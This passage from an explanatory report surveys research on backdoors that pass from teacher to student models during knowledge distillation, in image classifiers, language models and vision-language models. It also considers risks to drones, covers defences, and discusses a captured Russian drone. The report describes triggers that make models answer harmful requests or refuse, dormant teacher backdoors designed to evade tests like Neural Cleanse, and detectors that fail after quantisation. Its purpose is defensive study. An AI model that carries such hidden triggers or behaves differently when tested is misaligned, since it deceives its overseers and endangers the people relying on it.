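Wang and Zhao started with a harmless teacher and a trigger pattern so faint that it was almost invisible and had little effect on the teacher. They then fine-tuned the teacher, training it a little further until it assigned images with the trigger to the target class. In the main experiments, the teacher was a ResNet-34, and the trigger worked on it more than 99.9% of the time.

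They distilled this teacher into three smaller networks by three methods. Response-based distillation matches the teacher's soft labels, feature-based distillation matches its internal representations, and relation-based distillation preserves relationships in what the teacher has learned, such as which images resemble each other. The distillation images were clean, and none had been in the attacker's training data. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel images, and ImageNet-50 has 50 classes of larger photographs. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on clean images.

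| Images and distillation method | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | DenseNet-BC-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, response | 97.5% / 89.8% | 93.1% / 89.9% | 99.2% / 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10, feature | 99.0% / 85.6% | 89.1% / 84.7% | 99.9% / 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10, relation | 97.9% / 88.7% | 60.8% / 88.4% | 97.8% / 88.2% |
| ImageNet-50, response | 81.4% / 75.7% | 69.7% / 75.8% | 75.9% / 74.5% |
| ImageNet-50, feature | 97.1% / 68.1% | 98.5% / 69.3% | 91.9% / 62.6% |
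| ImageNet-50, relation | 95.8% / 74.5% | 78.9% / 73.8% | 94.6% / 74.3% |

Clean accuracy was 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points lower than in students of a harmless teacher, which a developer would not notice without a model to compare against. The same trigger worked on those harmless students less than 5% of the time, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the effect. But the success rates vary a lot, and an attacker who publishes a teacher doesn't know which student or method a developer will choose.

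Wang and Zhao propose that older backdoors were separate from the teacher's normal task, while theirs also slightly changes the soft labels the teacher gives to clean images. In their account, the student copies these changes and acquires the backdoor with them. Their tests of the developer's own settings fit this account, because the backdoor transferred best under the settings that help a student learn the most from its teacher. At a temperature of 1, where the small probabilities hardly affect training, the backdoor worked on 21% of images in a CIFAR-10 student, compared with 96% at a temperature of 3. With the temperature held at 5, raising the teacher's weight in the loss from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the success rate from 19% to more than 99%.

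Giving the teacher's outputs less weight barely affected the student's clean accuracy in this experiment, which stayed between 88% and 90% at every weight and temperature. But every CIFAR-10 image has a correct human label. A developer who distils because they have few labelled aerial photographs can't rely on labels in the same way.

### Triggers that work without a backdoor

Wang and Zhao also argue that some earlier attacks seemed to survive distillation only because their triggers were themselves adversarial patterns. Their main example is ADBA, which Ge and colleagues published in 2021 as the first backdoor designed to survive distillation. When Wang and Zhao added its trigger to images, CIFAR-10 students that nobody had attacked chose the target class 85% to 97% of the time, about as often as students of the ADBA teacher did. When they weakened the trigger until it had no effect on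 a teacher with no backdoor, the attack succeeded on only 7% to 19% of images.

On ImageNet-50, the ADBA trigger alone had almost no effect, and the attack cut the teacher's accuracy from 74% to 27%. This result is less certain than the one on CIFAR-10 because Wang and Zhao had no access to the original code and wrote their own version, which may have worked less well on large images.

A developer can remove a true backdoor by repairing the teacher or choosing a different one. If the trigger also fools models without a backdoor, neither step helps, and the developer needs a student that resists adversarial patterns in general.

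### A clean teacher and poisoned images

In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and Wu (2025) poisoned only the distillation data and left the teacher unchanged. The obvious way to poison that data fails, and theirs works, because of the loss described in the first section.

Suppose an attacker adds a photograph of a truck with a trigger on it to the training data and falsely labels it "bus". The teacher is clean, so the trigger doesn't affect its logits, which are still 5 for "truck", 3 for "bus" and 0 for "tree". The cross-entropy term trains the student to answer "bus", like the label, but the KL term trains it to answer "truck", like the teacher. Now suppose the attacker also alters the photograph so that it still looks like a truck to a person, but the teacher gives "bus" 5 and "truck" 3. The table compares the loss for a student that gives "truck" 5 and "bus" 3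 with the loss for one that gives "bus" 5 and "truck" 3, at a temperature of 4. As before, *a* is the weight of the teacher.

| Poisoned image | Student's answer | Loss at a = 0.5 | Loss at a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger only, teacher answers "truck" | Truck | 1.07 | 0.21 |
| Trigger only, teacher answers "truck" | Bus | 0.90 | 1.51 |
| Trigger and doctoring, teacher answers "bus" | Truck | 1.90 | 1.71 |
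| Trigger and doctoring, teacher answers "bus" | Bus | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Training moves the student towards the answer with the lower loss. With the trigger alone, "bus" gives a slightly lower loss when the label and the teacher are weighted equally, but a much higher loss when the teacher has most of the weight. With the doctored image, "bus" gives a far lower loss in both cases, because the label and the teacher's prediction are both "bus". A clean teacher therefore protects the student only from images that the teacher classifies correctly.

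The student might learn to react to the doctoring instead of the trigger. Ma and colleagues tested for this by putting the trigger on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, six of the eleven doctoring methods produced students that gave the target class for more than 90% of these images. The best reached 100%, and the worst only 6% to 13%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the doctoring sometimes gives the student an easier cue to learn than the trigger.

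Varying the teacher's weight confirmed the role of the loss. As the weight rose from 0 to 1, the success rate of triggers with false labels fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero, while the doctored images' success rate stayed above roughly 80%. At a weight of 1, the student ignores the supplied labels, so discarding untrusted labels does not protect against the doctored images. Shrinking the student from 11 million to 3 million parameters didn't help either, as the success rate stayed at 99% or more.

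In a separate test, Ma and colleagues replaced only 10% of the images of one class, or about 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time.

Two details weaken these results somewhat. The clean CIFAR-10 student was only 74% to 77% accurate, compared with about 90% for Wang and Zhao's, so a better-trained student may behave differently. On a ten-class selection from ImageNet, poisoned students with the newer transformer design classified 98% of chihuahua images containing the trigger as Egyptian cats, but students trained on clean data already did so for 29% or 39% of them, depending on the teacher. The poisoning accounts only for the difference, which is still large.

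### Triggers already present in clean data

An attacker may not need to tamper with the distillation data. Lee and colleagues looked for visual patterns already present in many ordinary photographs and used one as the backdoor's trigger. The developer's clean images then contain the trigger by chance, and the teacher's outputs on those images pass the backdoor to the student. Attack success rates in the students ranged from 94.8% to 99.0%, whereas those of ordinary backdoors had fallen below 1%. The teachers' accuracy on clean images dropped by 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points.

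The backdoor disappeared when Lee and colleagues left every image of the target class out of a 50-class distillation set. This is of little use to a drone developer, who doesn't know which class the attacker chose and has to keep every class the drone must recognise.

### Backdoors that lie dormant in the teacher

In all the attacks on teachers described so far, a developer who knew the trigger could detect the backdoor by testing the teacher with it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, built an attack called SCAR that evades this test. While training the teacher, they repeatedly simulated its distillation into a student and adjusted the teacher so that it classified triggered images correctly but the simulated student did not.

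On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 1.5% of images in a ResNet-50 teacher and on 77% to 99.9% in the students distilled from it with clean data. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, it worked on 2.1% of images in the teacher and 53% to 92% in the students. The attack also lowered the ImageNet teacher's accuracy on clean images from 70% to 64%, which might make a developer choose another model. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, checks whether a suspiciously small change can make a model assign any image to a particular class. It found no backdoor in two of three CIFAR-10 teachers and flagged the wrong classes in the third.

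Wang and Zhao doubt that SCAR plants a backdoor. They think its trigger is an adversarial pattern that fools most models, and that the teacher has learned to ignore it. In their simplified version of the attack, the trigger fooled students 84% to 88% of the time when it was strong enough to fool a harmless teacher too. With a much fainter trigger, the rate was below 5%. Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 0% for harmless models, but this is hard to reconcile with their method, which begins by optimising the trigger to mislead a harmless teacher and its student.

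The objection is persuasive but incomplete, because the simplified version leaves out the simulated student. When Chen and colleagues left it out of their own attack, success against one type of student fell from 86% to 31%, so the simulated student clearly contributes to the attack. Under either explanation, a developer who distils such a teacher gets a student that is vulnerable to a pattern the teacher resists, and no test of the teacher reveals the vulnerability.

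Other steps besides distillation can activate a dormant backdoor. The one in *BadBone* (2026) becomes active when a user adapts a downloaded image model to a new task by prompt learning, which takes less computation than retraining. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger worked on 0.1% of images in one test before adaptation, the same as for a clean model, and on close to 99% in standard tests afterwards. Neural Cleanse, a tool for detecting backdoors, flagged none of the six poisoned models. Security researchers know of no such attack on a deployed system.

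### Checking origins and testing the student

Abbasi and colleagues recommend checking where downloaded weights come from and whether anybody has altered them. None of the experiments above measures how much this helps. A checksum can prove that a file hasn't changed since its publisher released it, but it can't reveal a backdoor that the publisher planted. The attacks on teachers all assume a dishonest publisher, so users still have to decide which publishers to trust.

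Ma and colleagues propose two ways to screen distillation data, but tested neither. The first is to reject images whose label from the teacher changes after a slight alteration. The second is to look for groups of similar images that the teacher assigns to an unrelated class. Comparing the labels with the teacher's answers would not be enough, because the poisoned images are made so that the two match.

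Chen and colleagues advise developers to always test the student, even if the teacher has passed every check. The advice follows from their results, but they report detection results only for teachers, so they don't show how often a detector would catch the backdoor in a student.

Whether the developer tests before or after quantisation also matters. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) applied five defences to image classifiers with a simple, well-known backdoor, before and after quantisation. The defences detected the backdoor in 20% of cases at full precision but never after conversion to 8-bit numbers, although the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse probably failed partly because it searches for triggers using gradients, which measure how small changes to an image shift the model's output, and 8-bit arithmetic doesn't readily provide them.

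Drone models usually run in quantised form, so a developer who tests only the final version may be using a detector that no longer works. Testing only the full-precision student is also unsafe, because Pandey and Ye cite earlier research on backdoors that stay dormant until quantisation. It is sensible to run the detectors on the student before quantisation and then compare how the two versions behave, though nobody has measured how well this works.

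### Using distillation to clean a model

Distillation can also repair a backdoored model. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small set of clean images, then uses the copy as the teacher. The suspect model learns to respond most strongly to the same parts of an image as the copy does.

NAD worked well against BackWeak. Wang and Zhao used it to clean three types of teacher, then distilled each into a MobileNet-V2 student. With the ResNet-34 teacher, attack success in the student fell from 97.5% to 3.3%, the level of a harmless student, and clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 85.7%. Across the three teachers, the students lost 2.6 to 5.4 points of accuracy, while the teachers lost much more, up to 24 points. Wang and Zhao conclude that the small changes that carry their backdoor are easy to erase.

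The same method failed against SCAR. After Chen and colleagues cleaned the teacher with NAD, the trigger still worked in the students on 89% to 99.9% of images. If Wang and Zhao are right about SCAR, this is expected, because cleaning a teacher does not stop a pattern from working if it also fools clean models. Chen and colleagues had partial success with cleaning each image before the student classifies it, which reduced attack success from nearly 100% to between 53% and 76% but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points. On a drone, this would also take extra computing time, as cleaning frames for a tracker does.

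Developers who have a clean teacher can use it to retrain a poisoned student. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) tests this on a model that sorts unlabelled images into groups. The defenders used hand-screened clean images amounting to about 10% of the dataset. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 73.3% to 85.8%, and the researchers call the method a mitigation, not a complete solution. Its main requirement is a teacher known to be clean, which a developer with a suspicious downloaded model does not have.

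### What a drone developer can infer

These experiments used distilled models on image benchmarks, and the researchers added the triggers by editing image files. None of the experiments involved a drone or a physical attack. Wang and Zhao write that physical backdoor attacks on distilled models remain unexplored.

The faint triggers in BackWeak cover the whole image, so they would probably be of little use to an attacker without access to the drone's camera feed. A printed patch is more realistic. When Wang and Zhao replaced the faint pattern with a plain visible patch, the backdoor still worked 75% to 91% of the time in CIFAR-10 students. Abbasi and colleagues report that real objects such as stickers and sunglasses can work as triggers, but that their success depends on placement, viewing angle and image quality, all of which change constantly as a drone moves.

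Most of the experiments also test classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A drone more often needs a detector, which finds several objects and draws a box around each. According to Abbasi and colleagues, attackers can make a detector miss an object, and defences developed for classifiers don't automatically work on detectors.

A developer who downloads a teacher therefore can't use these figures to estimate how likely an attack on a drone is to succeed. They can infer that distilling with clean data removes carelessly made or outdated backdoors but not those designed to survive distillation, and that a clean scan of the teacher is weak evidence that the student is clean. A trustworthy teacher and trustworthy data are also separate requirements. Using a well-known public teacher makes poisoned data easier to produce, because the attacker can download the same model and check which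 doctored images it misclassifies.

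## Backdoors in distilled language and vision-language models

A drone that takes typed instructions needs a model that turns language into flight commands. *Large Language Model-based Multi-Task UAVs* (Feng, Snoussi and colleagues, 2023) proposes making a small one by copying a large one. CodeT5, a smaller open model, is first trained to imitate closed language models. It is then trained on drone data to specialize in flight-control code, and finally used as the teacher for a still lighter student that can run on the drone. The lead researchers work at the University of Technology of Troyes in France, and one of their partners works at Beihang University in Beijing.

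Feng and colleagues call the first step a "mimicry attack" and the closed models its "victims", but the copying also puts the copiers at risk. They can't inspect a closed model's weights or training data, so they can't know whether an unusual phrase in an instruction would change the code the model writes. A backdoor in a language model works like one in an image classifier, except that the trigger is usually a word or phrase and the hidden behaviour can be any text, such as a refusal or a wrong command.

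A later version for a flight simulator adds a human check. In *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments*, Feng, Snoussi and colleagues (2026) trained CodeT5 partly on examples that ChatGPT had written, and their software shows the user each line of code for approval before running it. This safeguard is limited because users can miss errors. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the drone to move forward 2 metres, then approves a command to fly at 2 metres per second for two seconds, which would carry it about 4 metres.

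### Why rare triggers get lost

The evidence on backdoor inheritance comes from general-purpose language models. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six existing backdoors, each of which made a Llama 2 chat model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They distilled each backdoored teacher into a clean Llama 2 by matching the teacher's token probabilities on Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to 10% to 93% of requests, while the students did so for fewer than 6%. As with ordinary image backdoors, the triggers were rare in the distillation data, appearing in about 1% of the instructions or fewer.

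Lee and colleagues later solved the same problem in images by using a pattern that clean photographs already contain. De Muri and colleagues' attack, T-MTB, similarly uses a combination of words that are each common in the data a developer is likely to use but seldom occur together.

Suppose a teacher begins a harmful answer with a probability of 0.01% on most prompts, 0.5% on prompts that contain one of the trigger words, and 95% on prompts that contain all of them. A developer who reads the teacher's answers will find almost nothing wrong, because all the words rarely appear together. But a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities sees the higher 0.5% probability on every prompt with one of the words, perhaps thousands of times, and learns to connect those words with the behaviour. Consistent with this explanation, transfer grew stronger as De Muri and colleagues put more examples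 containing at least one of the words back into the data.

The experiments tested two hidden behaviours, answering harmful requests and replying in French. The table gives the share of the student model's answers that showed each behaviour.

| Teacher and student | Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Harmful answers | 63.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers | 25.3% | 5.1% |
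| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Harmful answers | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Replies in French | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Replies in French | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Replies in French | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The French results are much better evidence of a backdoor than the harmful-answer results, because two of the three students in the harmful-answer test had become unsafe in general and the Mistral student didn't react to the trigger at all. The same Mistral model picked up the French backdoor more strongly than any other student, even though its teacher came from a different company.

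The attacker also has to guess which dataset the developer will use for distillation. With a trigger chosen for Alpaca, the attack succeeded on 23.9% of requests in a student distilled on Alpaca, but on only 7.8% and 8.9% in students distilled on two other datasets. Students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, so the two lower rates show no sign that the backdoor transferred. Preparing the attack for all three datasets at once raised the rates on the other two datasets to 59.9% and 36.9%, but lowered the rate on Alpaca to 16.9%.

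*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) used a trigger of the same kind to test whether a backdoor passes to the student through the teacher's text or its probabilities. The backdoor made the teacher refuse requests containing the trigger, and the students' training data contained no backdoor examples. Students trained on the text of the teacher's answers refused at most 3% of triggered requests. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the same prompts refused between 19.0% and 85.5%, and in both model families the smaller student refused less often than the larger one.

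Text can still pass other properties of a teacher to a student. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on questions from a science test, and students that learned only from the teachers' unrelated text improved on the test by almost five percentage points on average. The researchers suggest that training on test questions shifts a teacher's answers broadly, whereas a backdoor barely changes ordinary answers.

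### Selectivity, and how much a student learns by itself

In those experiments the student's data contained no complete triggers. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied students whose data did contain them. They distilled teachers from three model families on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which (5%) contained a rare two-letter string that made the teacher refuse. The students had 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5) or 1 billion (Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3).

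A student that refuses whenever it sees the string may have learned that exact trigger, or it may refuse whenever an instruction contains something odd. To tell these apart, Sumit and colleagues also tried six other strings of the same length. Their measure, selectivity, is

S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆) / 6

where *A* is the share of instructions refused with the real trigger and each *C* is the share refused with one of the other strings. For example, the Qwen teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the instruction refused 99.5% of the time when it was there. This looks like a perfect backdoor, but they also refused 99.0% of the time with a wrong string, which gives a selectivity of 0.995 − 0.990 = 0.005. They had learned to refuse almost any instruction with a strange ending. Their students refused 95.0% of the time with the trigger and 43.7% with a wrong string, a selectivity of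 0.51. Judged by attack success alone, the students look slightly safer than their teachers, but their backdoor is actually better hidden, because a typing error is less likely to set it off.

Sumit and colleagues then trained students without a teacher. They used the same prompts with human-written answers and attached the refusal to the 150 triggered prompts. The table compares average selectivity.

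| Family and position of trigger | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, at the end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, anywhere | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama, anywhere | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, anywhere | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from 150 examples alone as with a teacher's help. Checking the teacher would not have protected them from an attacker who could write both the prompts and the answers. The Qwen student refused only about 10% of triggered instructions after training on the examples alone. Training on the teacher's text raised this to 62%, and adding the teacher's probabilities raised it to 95%.

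Qwen's student model is half the size of the other two students, so it may have had too little capacity to learn the trigger while also fitting human-written answers. Text from a teacher in the same family is easier to imitate, which may have left more capacity for the poisoned examples. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the three families also differ in their original training and in the relative sizes of teacher and student.

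The text-only result doesn't contradict Mansurov and colleagues. Their data never triggered the hidden refusal, so the text contained no examples of it. Here, 150 of the teacher's answers were refusals. When Sumit and colleagues removed every triggered prompt from the data, selectivity fell to almost zero in all three families. In the Qwen students, 60 triggered prompts were also too few to establish the backdoor, while 150 were enough.

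A test can also miss a backdoor if it puts the trigger in the wrong part of the instruction. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of instructions also reacted to it in the middle 44% to 89% of the time. Their students did so only 10% to 14% of the time, but still refused at least 85% of instructions that ended with it.

### When the student writes and the teacher marks

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. The second phase of Qwen3-VL's distillation works this way. The method seems safer than copying a teacher's answers, because the student starts out harmless and nobody gives it a bad answer to imitate. A developer could also delete any bad answers the student writes.

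*On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that neither feature protects much against backdoors. The researchers planted a backdoor in four language-model teachers that made them answer harmful requests when a rare but natural word appeared in the prompt. When only 0.5% of about 10,000 distillation prompts contained the word, the students gave harmful answers to 32% to 72% of triggered requests. Even when the researchers deleted every harmful answer before the teacher scored it, the success rate still rose with the share of triggered prompts in much the same way.

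Deletion fails because the teacher scores all the words the student could have written next, including those it didn't choose. Take a backdoor that makes a model refuse, and let *p* be the student's probability of beginning with a refusal and *t* the teacher's. In a companion paper on images, *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026), Fu and colleagues derive how strongly one training step pushes the student towards refusing. Leaving out how each model divides its probability among individual words, the push is proportional to

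p(1 − p) × [ln(t / (1 − t)) − ln(p / (1 − p))]

This formula does not include the word the student wrote. If the teacher would refuse and the student writes a good answer, training on that answer still makes the student more likely to refuse next time.

The formula also predicts that the backdoor grows slowly at first, almost unnoticed, and then very quickly. If the teacher's probability is 0.9, the push is about 0.009 when the student's probability is 0.001, 0.07 when it is 0.01, and 0.40 when it is 0.1, which is more than forty times the first value.

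Another test provides evidence that the probabilities play a role. In the text experiments, Fu and colleagues averaged the teacher's predictions for each prompt with and without the trigger, and trained the student on that average whether or not the trigger was present. The student then behaved almost the same with and without the trigger.

On-policy distillation passed on the backdoor more strongly than older methods. When 2% of prompts contained the trigger and Llama 3.2 was both teacher and student, the attack succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 53% to 62% for three kinds of distillation on fixed answers. However, the on-policy students also gave harmful answers to 15.8% of requests without the trigger, and this figure varied widely between runs.

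### Visual backdoors in smaller students

In the image experiments, the teachers learned to refuse to describe pictures that contained a small, faint patch of texture. Fu and colleagues then mixed pictures containing the patch into the distillation data. The success rates below come from a captioning task, after 100 training steps for InternVL and 400 for the other two pairs.

| Teacher and student | Largest share of triggered pictures with no success | Next share tested | Share after that |
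|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B to 3B | 7.5% | 72.8% success at 10% | 98.6% success at 12.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B to 2B | 2.5% | 72.0% success at 5% | 85.0% success at 7.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B to 7B | 10% | 99.4% success at 12.5% | 99.8% success at 15% |

The students refused less than 1.5% of clean pictures on average in all of these tests, so a developer who checked only ordinary captions would have noticed little. Deleting the student's refusals during training again failed to stop the backdoor. Its success rate after deletion was between 78% and 99.7% across six pairs of models, including three in which the student was no smaller than its teacher or differed only slightly from it in origin. The same filter weakened the backdoor considerably under the two older distillation methods, because much of the backdoor in those methods reaches the student through refusals in the teacher's fixed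 answers.

Early testing is unreliable because the backdoor behavior starts suddenly. In one series with Qwen2.5-VL, where 10% of pictures contained the trigger, the student refused none of the triggered pictures at step 350, 74% at step 400, and 98% by step 800. Its probability of starting a response with a refusal began to rise before any refusals appeared, but only someone who already has the trigger can measure that.

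Developers often save memory by comparing the teacher's and student's predictions for only the most likely words instead of the whole vocabulary, and the risk depends on which model's top words they use. With the teacher's top 10 or 50 words, a 2.5% share of triggered pictures was enough for the backdoor to succeed almost every time, but the student also refused nearly all clean pictures, which would be obvious to users. With the student's own top words, false refusals stayed below 1%, but the backdoor needed a 12.5% share of triggered pictures to succeed at least 90% of the time.

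An attacker who controls only the teacher has a harder task but can still succeed. Fu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-VL teacher to keep answering normally but give refusals a slightly higher probability when a faint texture, the trigger, covered the whole picture. After distillation on clean pictures, the 3-billion-parameter student refused 73% of triggered pictures and about 5% of clean ones. The researchers suspect that textures in ordinary photographs partly activate the teacher's backdoor, but say the mechanism remains unclear.

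### How far this reaches drones

These experiments all used distilled models, but none involved a drone or a physical attack. The researchers added the visual triggers to image files. As with BackWeak, a small patch is a more realistic threat to a drone than a faint texture over the whole image.

The change of model size, at least, is realistic. *PAWN* (2026) reports drone flights in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B ran on a cloud server and used about 16 GB of graphics memory, as much as the entire memory of the Jetson Orin NX computers used in other flights. Distilling it into the 3-billion-parameter version is an obvious step for a builder who wants to do without the server. Whether a backdoor would transfer to the smaller model depends on several conditions.

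**Share of triggered data.** An attacker would find it difficult to get a trigger patch into one in ten pictures in a builder's private flight recordings, but much easier if the builder downloads a dataset from the teacher's publisher. In on-policy distillation of text, 0.5% of the data was enough. That is only about 50 prompts, which a person skimming the data could miss. T-MTB needs no complete triggers in the data, but the attacker has to guess which words are common there. This should be easy for drone instructions because their vocabulary is small. However, words such as "turn", "left" and "building" would also appear together by chance, which would activate the backdoor and expose it.

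A builder who collects only text from a closed model, not its probabilities, as in the first step of the 2023 system, is fairly well protected against backdoors of the T-MTB type if the prompts are clean. An open-weight teacher is easier to inspect but gives a backdoor more ways to reach the student. The Troyes group has since moved to an open-weight teacher, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. In *Hybrid Distillation with CoT Guidance for Edge-Drone Control Code Generation*, the students learn from its written reasoning and also match its internal representations. *Query, Align, and Distill* (2026) similarly trains a small navigation student to copy both its teacher's attention and its choice of actions. The student ran at 51.6 steps a second on a Jetson Nano but has not yet controlled a physical robot. None of the language-model experiments above tested whether a backdoor can pass through internal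 representations, as it did in the image classifiers of BackWeak.

Choosing a teacher and student from different model families does not reliably prevent a backdoor from transferring. T-MTB's French backdoor passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, and Fu and colleagues' visual backdoor passed from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to InternVL2.5-4B, which has a different image-processing network. The second transfer was easier than it appears, because the language part of InternVL2.5-4B is itself a Qwen2.5 model and the two vocabularies are almost identical. *Hybrid Distillation with CoT Guidance for Edge-Drone Control Code Generation* uses a DeepSeek teacher with Llama and Qwen students, a combination that nobody has tested for backdoors.

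Builders usually train a general student further on flight data and then quantise it before use. The experiments stop before either step, so it is unknown how much of a backdoor would remain. The hidden behaviour would also have to affect the flight. A refusal would stop a model that writes control code, and it might look like normal behaviour, because the students in *Hybrid Distillation with CoT Guidance for Edge-Drone Control Code Generation* learn to reply that a drone's software does not support a function. A model that outputs waypoints cannot express a refusal, so an attacker would have to plant a wrong movement instead.

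*FlowHijack* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a robot arm perform the wrong action when a particular object or arrangement, such as an upside-down cup, is in view. The attack poisons the robot model's training data and does not involve distillation. *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies on-policy distillation to models of the same general type, so both methods could be applied to the same robot model. A drone model that learns from flight controllers, like that of Dang and colleagues, is not exposed to a tampered language-model teacher at that stage, but its underlying model could still contain a backdoor.

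### Defences that researchers have measured

De Muri and colleagues tested no defences. In their image experiments, Fu and colleagues tested only one defence, deleting refusals. In their text experiments, they compared five defences on the Llama 3.2 student, with the trigger in 2% of prompts, and measured the percentage of harmful requests that the student answered.

| Defence | How it works | With trigger | Without trigger |
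|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Difference Gated Distillation | Replaces suspicious teacher probabilities during training | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| ONION | Removes words that don't fit the sentence | 30.8% | 21.7% |
| Fine-mixing | Blends in weights from a clean model | 40.8% | 23.3% |
| Fine-pruning | Removes parts of the network that clean inputs hardly use | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | Trains further on clean examples | 55.0% | 31.7% |

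Fu and colleagues propose Difference Gated Distillation, which replaces uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms and gets the teacher's probabilities for both versions. If the probabilities differ by more than a set threshold, the student learns from those for the rewritten version. The method requires extra computation during training but none on the drone. With the loosest threshold they tried, 40% of attacks succeeded, and the student scored 78% on an instruction-following test and 64% on a general knowledge test. The threshold they chose lowered those scores to 71% and 60%.

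The method replaces uncommon words with synonyms, so it suits the attack it was tested on, whose triggers were uncommon words. It would probably miss T-MTB, whose triggers are common words, and it can't remove a trigger patch from a photograph because it only replaces words.

Screening the prompts takes fewer resources and completely blocked Sumit and colleagues' simple trigger, provided that the developer finds every copy of it. They also recommend giving teacher and student the same test inputs, trying a suspected trigger in several positions, and training a comparison student without the teacher. These tests require a suspected trigger, which a drone builder who downloads a model rarely has. Limits outside the model don't require knowing the trigger. The conventional planner on Wu and colleagues' drone would keep it from hitting a wall whatever its model had learned, but if the model chose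 the wrong destination, the planner would still fly the drone there.

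## What a captured drone gives away

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor needs access to the model before the drone flies. If the drone comes down in enemy territory without exploding, its computer and everything stored on it may survive, which would give the enemy access to the model after the flight.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front, and one of them killed three civilians. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone's onboard software had chosen its final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises that report, which relies on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model, with a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator. It flew in a group of about six that sent no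 radio signals. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), these were the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from such a system.

According to DroneXL, operators sent the drone towards the petrol station, where its software picked an exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

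Ukrainian officials said the drone's Jetson Orin computer was unencrypted. According to Meduza, this let experts view the terrain images that the drone could use to stay on course. They also examined its code, which they said showed what kinds of targets it had learned to recognise and attack.

These claims come from one side in a war, and the public can't check them. The reporters photographed Jetson modules in the wreckage of two other drones, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the remains of the one that caused the deaths. None of the accounts cited here mentions an independent examination of the files. It is easier to believe that the drone carried the module, because Ukrainian investigators had already linked the same Nvidia board to three other families of Russian weapons, according to DroneXL. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*,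 adds that Nvidia does not sell the board in Russia but buyers can get it through resale markets.

In this case a real drone was physically captured, but nothing found so far shows whether its model was distilled. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the weapon as trained in simulation to hunt specific objects, but a developer can use simulated images with or without a teacher model. Even the weights might not settle the question, because a distilled network can have exactly the same structure as one trained on human labels.

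### What readable files are worth

An opponent who can read the weights has a white-box copy of the model and can search for images that cause errors, as Hanfeld and colleagues did with the published weights of PULP-Frontnet. The copy becomes less useful when the manufacturer retrains the model, which may happen quickly. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told the New York Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes to fix them.

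The other files are useful too. Terrain images show where a drone was prepared to navigate, and defenders can use a list of target types to decide what to guard. An opponent who wants the capability can distil the captured model into their own student model without the original training data.

Investigators can use the same files as evidence. A list of target types shows what the software could look for, but showing what it did on 6 July would take a record of that flight. DroneXL argues that a chip on a circuit board proves only that the hardware was there, but it goes slightly too far in adding that readable code proves what the hardware was doing.

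The list would still be strong evidence of intent. Local officials said that the autonomous tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. If the code lists propane tanks as targets, a strike on a petrol station is hard to explain as a malfunction. Encryption would have hidden the list from investigators as well as from the Ukrainian military. But anybody can alter an unencrypted, unsigned file, so how far a court could rely on it would depend on how carefully investigators had handled it.

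### How a protected Jetson starts

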